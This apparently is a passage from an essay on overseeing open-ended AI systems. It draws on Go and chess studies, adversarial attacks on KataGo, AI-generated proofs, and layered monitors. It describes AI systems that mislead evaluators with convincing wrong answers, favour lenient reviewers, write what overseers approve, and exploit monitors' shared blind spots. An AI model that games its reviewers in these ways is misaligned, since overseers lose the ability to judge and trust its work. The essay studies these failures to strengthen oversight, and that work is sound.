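Secrecy makes verification harder because fewer people can look for mistakes. Most outsiders have to rely on the companies and on briefed officials. Sometimes, though, a result is hard to find but easy to check, even without knowing the method. For example, a laboratory that had discovered a fast way to factor large numbers could publish the factors of numbers that outsiders had chosen, and anyone could confirm them by multiplying. Attackers would still learn from the demonstration that such a method exists, which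 might encourage them to look for it.

Withholding the methods mainly gives organisations time to change their encryption. The companies point out that other laboratories are also making progress, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In the first half of 2027, they plan to move their own systems to newer forms of encryption that don't have these weaknesses. Once most other organisations have done the same, publishing the methods should do much less harm, although people who have stored old encrypted messages might then be able to read them.

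## Keeping reviewers able to follow the system

Where no automatic check exists, oversight depends on people who can tell good artifacts from bad ones and who keep learning as the artifacts change. Learnability, as Hughes and colleagues define it, does not guarantee that reviewers can do this. It requires only that observers get better at predicting artifacts, and someone can get better at predicting a system's work without getting better at judging it.

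### Predicting a paper and judging it

Suppose a reviewer has read 200 papers by an AI system that does machine-learning research. She can predict that the next one will propose a small change to a training method, compare it with four older methods, report a gain of a point or two and end with a cautious paragraph about limitations. But she may still have no idea whether the gain is real, because a write-up can look much the same either way, as Owen and Bye found with lucky reruns.

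Cross-entropy makes the difference easy to see. Let x be the text of the paper and c be whether its main result is correct. If the reviewer gives probabilities for both, her loss in bits is:

ℓ = log₂ 1/P(x) + log₂ 1/P(c | x)

The first term measures how badly she predicted the text, and the second how badly she judged the result after reading it.

Suppose two reviewers assess paper 201. One has read 50 earlier papers, and her two terms average 10,000 bits and 0.5 bits. A reviewer who is 89 per cent sure of each verdict and right 89 per cent of the time would average 0.5 bits on the second term. The other has read all 200 earlier papers, and his terms average 9,000 bits and 1 bit. He knows the system's habits so well that he has stopped checking, and his verdicts are no better than coin tosses. The longer history has cut the total loss by almost 1,000 bits, as learnability requires, but his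 verdicts are less accurate than hers.

An overseer could choose a loss that counts only c. But scoring the verdicts requires knowing which papers were right, and in the cases that matter here, finding out may take years. The overseer can score predictions of the text on the day the paper arrives, and so may be tempted to measure those instead.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides a lot of evidence on whether people can learn from a system much better than they are. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played in the first 60 moves of their games between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they had KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, choose its own move and compared the two moves' chances of winning. If the player's move gives a 52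 per cent chance and KataGo's gives 55, the player scores 97 out of 100.

Scores changed little between 1950 and 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues call a move "novel" if it is the first in a game to create an unrecorded sequence. Before the strong programs arrived, novel moves scored 0.61 points below other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to 0.09. These amounts are small for a single move but add up, since each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

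Memorising the programs' moves may explain part of the professionals' improvement, but it can't explain all of it. About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, and when Shin and colleagues excluded these, the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 also got better, although by move 21, 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before. The professionals also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

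The study has no comparison group of professionals who never encountered the programs, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether the novelty caused the better play. Hughes and colleagues cite the study for the claim that people can win more often against AlphaGo by learning from it, but the study did not measure this because all the games were between humans. It also didn't test whether players became better at predicting AlphaGo's later policies, which learnability requires. It did find that people became better at choosing moves in positions that nobody had seen before, which is arguably more useful to an overseer.

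### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find particular ideas inside a chess program and teach them, whereas the Go players learned whatever they happened to pick up. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for patterns of activity in its neural network that were stronger along the preferred line at every step. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.

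The researchers then tested whether a concept could be taught to another program, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A further filter kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both stages.

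Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human study. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
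| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score went from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to the same square by a detour, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king. Four moves later, White could give up the queen for two lesser pieces and have the better position. Without that pawn advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

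This is an encouraging result from a very small study. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses can't give a standard error below about 0.32, so the gain is less certain than it looks. The new puzzles may also have been easier than the old ones. Unlike the student programs, the grandmasters had no comparison group trained on random positions, and Schut and colleagues accept that some of the improvement may come from players learning to look for strange moves in general.

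Scoring players on whether they choose AlphaZero's move also doesn't separate prediction from judgement, because a player could guess the move without seeing why it was good. Conversely, an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes players who named AlphaZero's move as a possibility and then chose something else.

### What good play does not reveal

Professionals had been studying strong Go programs for years when researchers found a major weakness in some of them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. The first tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers blocked that trick, they trained a second program, which lured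 KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

Both programs play Go poorly in general and lose to human amateurs, but they have learned what KataGo gets wrong. The ring strategy is simple enough for people to use, and a human expert won 14 of 15 games with it against a strong program. Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the weakness.

Someone who studied KataGo's ordinary games would probably not have noticed this. KataGo learns by playing itself, so it tends to fix the mistakes that its own style of play exposes, and its other mistakes seldom come up. Reviewers who study an open-ended system's artifacts have a similar problem, because the artifacts only show how the system behaves in situations it reached by itself. Finding other failures requires people or programs that deliberately try to cause them. Sheth and colleagues recommend testing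 the whole open-ended process this way as it runs, because the results for one version may not apply to the next.

The Go study used KataGo to judge human moves. That is probably still reasonable because professionals rarely try to build rings around each other's stones, but KataGo would be a poor judge of games in which they did.

### Making AI proofs readable

In mathematics, some people now work on turning AI results into something others can learn from. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (23 November 2026), presents a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. The method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of links. Researchers had looked for such a method for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were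 "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

Checking the method's answer for one network is easy. Suppose three towns have possible links costing 1, 2 and 3, and the method picks the two cheapest. The link it left out costs at least as much as either link it could replace, so the choice is right. The same test works for a network of any size. But the paper's claim covers every network, so somebody has to follow the proof, as with the unit distance result.

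People who follow the proof, rather than only being told it is correct, can also see which idea made the proof work, whether it applies elsewhere and what the next result is likely to need. In *OpenAI Math Dump Hits My Home*, Le (2026) describes how OpenAI solved two problems about distances in networks that he and his friends had studied for more than a decade. An obvious next step was to combine the two results, but he thought it was more important to understand them than to produce another.

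A computer-checked proof doesn't remove the need for this work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, some with computer-checked proofs. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of them yet. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. Some of its citations were irrelevant, and it relied on earlier work without explaining why known obstacles didn't apply. She asked Astra what one component of the proof guaranteed, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper.

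So a specialist was using an AI system to explain an AI-generated proof. This is fairly safe with a computer-checked theorem, because a bad explanation can't make the theorem false. But a bad explanation could still give her a wrong idea of why the theorem is true, and that would affect how she judges the next paper.

### Whether explanation can keep pace

If explaining one result took three specialists a month, explaining 372 would take 93 person-years. Most results would need less time, but some need more. Landymore (2026) reports in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems* that mathematicians were still trying to understand OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in late September. New results have kept appearing in the meantime. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a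 proof of a central conjecture in algebraic complexity on the same day as the paper on connecting networks, and that OpenAI released another proof a few hours later.

AI can speed up the explaining too. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces*, another paper from November, discloses that its authors developed the main ideas in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra, used it to improve the writing, and verified that everything was correct and original. People who help find a result presumably understand much of it by the time it is finished. That should leave less to explain afterwards than when a laboratory delivers a finished proof, but working this way also limits the system to the speed of the conversation.

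Whether explanation keeps pace therefore depends a good deal on what the system may do with results that people haven't explained yet. Suppose it produces ten results a week and people can explain four. After a year, 312 results are unexplained. If the system may build on all of them, reviewers will soon meet papers that rest on results they have never studied, and each new paper will take them longer. If it may build only on explained results, the backlog still grows, but reviewers always know what a new paper rests on. Sheth and colleagues propose something similar, with people filtering which artifacts pass into later rounds. However, the system then can't pursue a line of work until someone has explained its first step.

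An overseer doesn't need to understand everything equally well. A theorem that nobody uses can wait, but explanations should start with the results that many later artifacts depend on or that somebody wants to apply outside the laboratory.

### Critique, debate and layers of review

When people can't read everything, AI systems can do some of the reviewing. In the simplest arrangement, critique, a second model looks for faults and a person checks only the faults it reports. If a system states that 8,633 is prime and a critic answers that it is divisible by 89, the person can check this with one division. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

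Both arrangements depend on somebody finding the fault. Suppose the system falsely states that a certain 200-digit number has no prime factor ending in 7. If the system can factor the number and the critic can't, the critic has no counterexample to show the judge, and the judge can't tell the false statement from a true one. The risk of missing a false statement grows with the gap in ability between the system and its critic, particularly for claims that something does not exist. A weaker critic can still be useful if it finds a fault that is easy to point out.

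The attacks on KataGo give some idea of how much a stronger judge helps. KataGo has to evaluate positions that an opponent has prepared to mislead it, although playing Go is not the same as reviewing. The ring-building program won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The program won 95.7 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 possibilities per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million possibilities per move, about 2,400 times as many, the program still won 72 per cent.

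The attacker was also a much weaker player in general, so comparing overall ability would have predicted the wrong winner. Its advantage was that it had trained against this particular opponent and could run the opponent's network as many times as needed. A system that trains against a fixed reviewer has the same advantage. So, as with proxy observers, an overseer needs some reviewers that are not used in training, even if they are weaker than the ones that are.

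Sheth and colleagues recommend several layers of review, in which monitors that are cheap to run screen every output and pass the worrying ones to more capable supervisors. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a week, of which 20 are harmful. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of the harmful outputs and 1 per cent of the harmless ones would give people a manageable 118 or so outputs to read each week, but would miss two harmful ones. Adding a second monitor that also misses one in ten would reduce this to about one every five weeks if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, but two would still get through every week if both monitors missed the same ones.

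Monitors could realistically share blind spots. The program that learned to beat KataGo also beat other superhuman Go programs it had never played, which came from different developers but had learned the game in similar ways. Adding a third or fourth monitor built on a similar language model may therefore help much less than it would if the monitors' errors were independent.

The final layer usually consists of people, and a system can learn to persuade them. Sheth and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wen and colleagues on language models that learn to mislead their evaluators with convincing but wrong answers. If training rewards a judge's approval, a wrong answer that the judge accepts earns as much reward as a right one. Suppose half of a system's answers are correct, and a judge approves 95 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 62.5 per cent. If the system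 gets better at arguing and the judge begins to approve 60 per cent of its wrong answers, the rate rises to 77.5 per cent. The system then appears to the overseer to be improving, although half of its answers are still wrong.

Sheth and colleagues expect this to be worse in open-ended systems, because later artifacts build on earlier ones. A persuasive mistake can become an accepted premise. A system that can choose among its reviewers will also probably favour the most lenient, as the agents did in a study by Kirgis and colleagues.

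### Overseers that evolve with the system

A fixed reviewer will eventually meet artifacts unlike anything it was built for. Sheth and colleagues therefore propose specialised AI overseers that develop alongside the main system and focus on safety. These overseers would learn to assess new kinds of artifact and adjust their uncertainty as the search continues. They might also be open-ended themselves.

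That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If open-ended systems are as unpredictable as Sheth and colleagues argue, people can't predict an open-ended overseer either. Adding another overseer to monitor the first would only raise the same problem for the new one.

The objection is weaker than it seems, because an overseer's verdicts can be much simpler than the artifacts it reviews. If the overseer can only accept or reject, someone who knows nothing about it can assign each outcome a probability of 50% and have a prediction loss of no more than 1 bit per verdict. But if people can't do better than that, they have no idea what the overseer will accept.

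The evolving overseer's authority matters more. Suppose it can stop an artifact or send it to people for review, but can't approve anything that the existing checks would have stopped. If it behaves strangely, it will raise false alarms and waste time, and it will miss some dangers that would have got past the other checks anyway. People can tolerate an unpredictable overseer under these limits, provided they don't relax the other checks because they trust it. If it can approve artifacts by itself, its mistakes can let through dangerous artifacts that the other checks would have stopped.

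An overseer and a system that evolve together may also end up with the same weaknesses. KataGo improved by playing against ever stronger copies of itself, so its opponent kept pace about as closely as an opponent can, yet neither side discovered the ring. Sheth and colleagues themselves warn that components which each behave well can settle into harmful patterns when they interact. For example, the system might come to write what the overseer tends to approve. Regular tests with attackers from outside the pair would help reveal these problems.

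### When only the AI reviewer can still learn

Suppose an AI reviewer and a group of engineers both follow another system that designs batteries, and each forecasts the energy per kilogram of its week 50 design. The table gives invented figures for their average errors, in watt-hours per kilogram.

| History seen | AI reviewer's error | Engineers' error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 14 | 15 |
| 20 weeks | 11 | 12 |
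| 30 weeks | 8 | 12 |
| 40 weeks | 6 | 13 |

The AI reviewer's error falls at every step, as learnability requires. The engineers stop improving after week 20 and later get slightly worse, so for them the system is no longer learnable. There is still plenty to learn from the designs, which haven't become random, but the engineers can't learn it.

In the chess study, every concept shown to the grandmasters had already passed a test of whether a program could learn it. Yet the grandmasters, who were some of the best chess players in the world, did not improve their scores on five of the 13 concepts. Some of those failures are probably bad luck, because there were only four puzzles per concept before and after. Even so, a test on an AI student was not enough to show that people would learn a concept.

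The change could look like progress from outside. The AI reviewer's reports would stay clear and its forecasts would improve. People would approve artifacts faster and overturn fewer of its verdicts, since they would have less and less reason of their own to disagree. If asked to explain an approval, they might paraphrase the AI reviewer's explanation. None of these signs proves that people can no longer follow the system, because a very good reviewer working with well-informed people would produce most of them too.

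To tell the two situations apart, an overseer can have people record their verdicts before they see the AI reviewer's, and can add artifacts containing deliberate errors to the queue. Suppose people find 30 of 40 planted errors in January and 12 of 40 in June, while the AI reviewer finds 36 both times. In June, the combined process still catches nearly all the errors, but people miss most of them. The overseer can then slow the system down, put more effort into explanation, or decide openly to rely on the AI reviewer for this kind of work.

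Planted errors test reviewers only on mistakes that somebody knew how to make. A person who had never heard of the ring strategy would not have thought to test KataGo with it. As the artifacts get harder, fewer people will be able to write an error that looks convincing. If the overseer can no longer find anyone to do this, that is a sign that people have stopped following the system.
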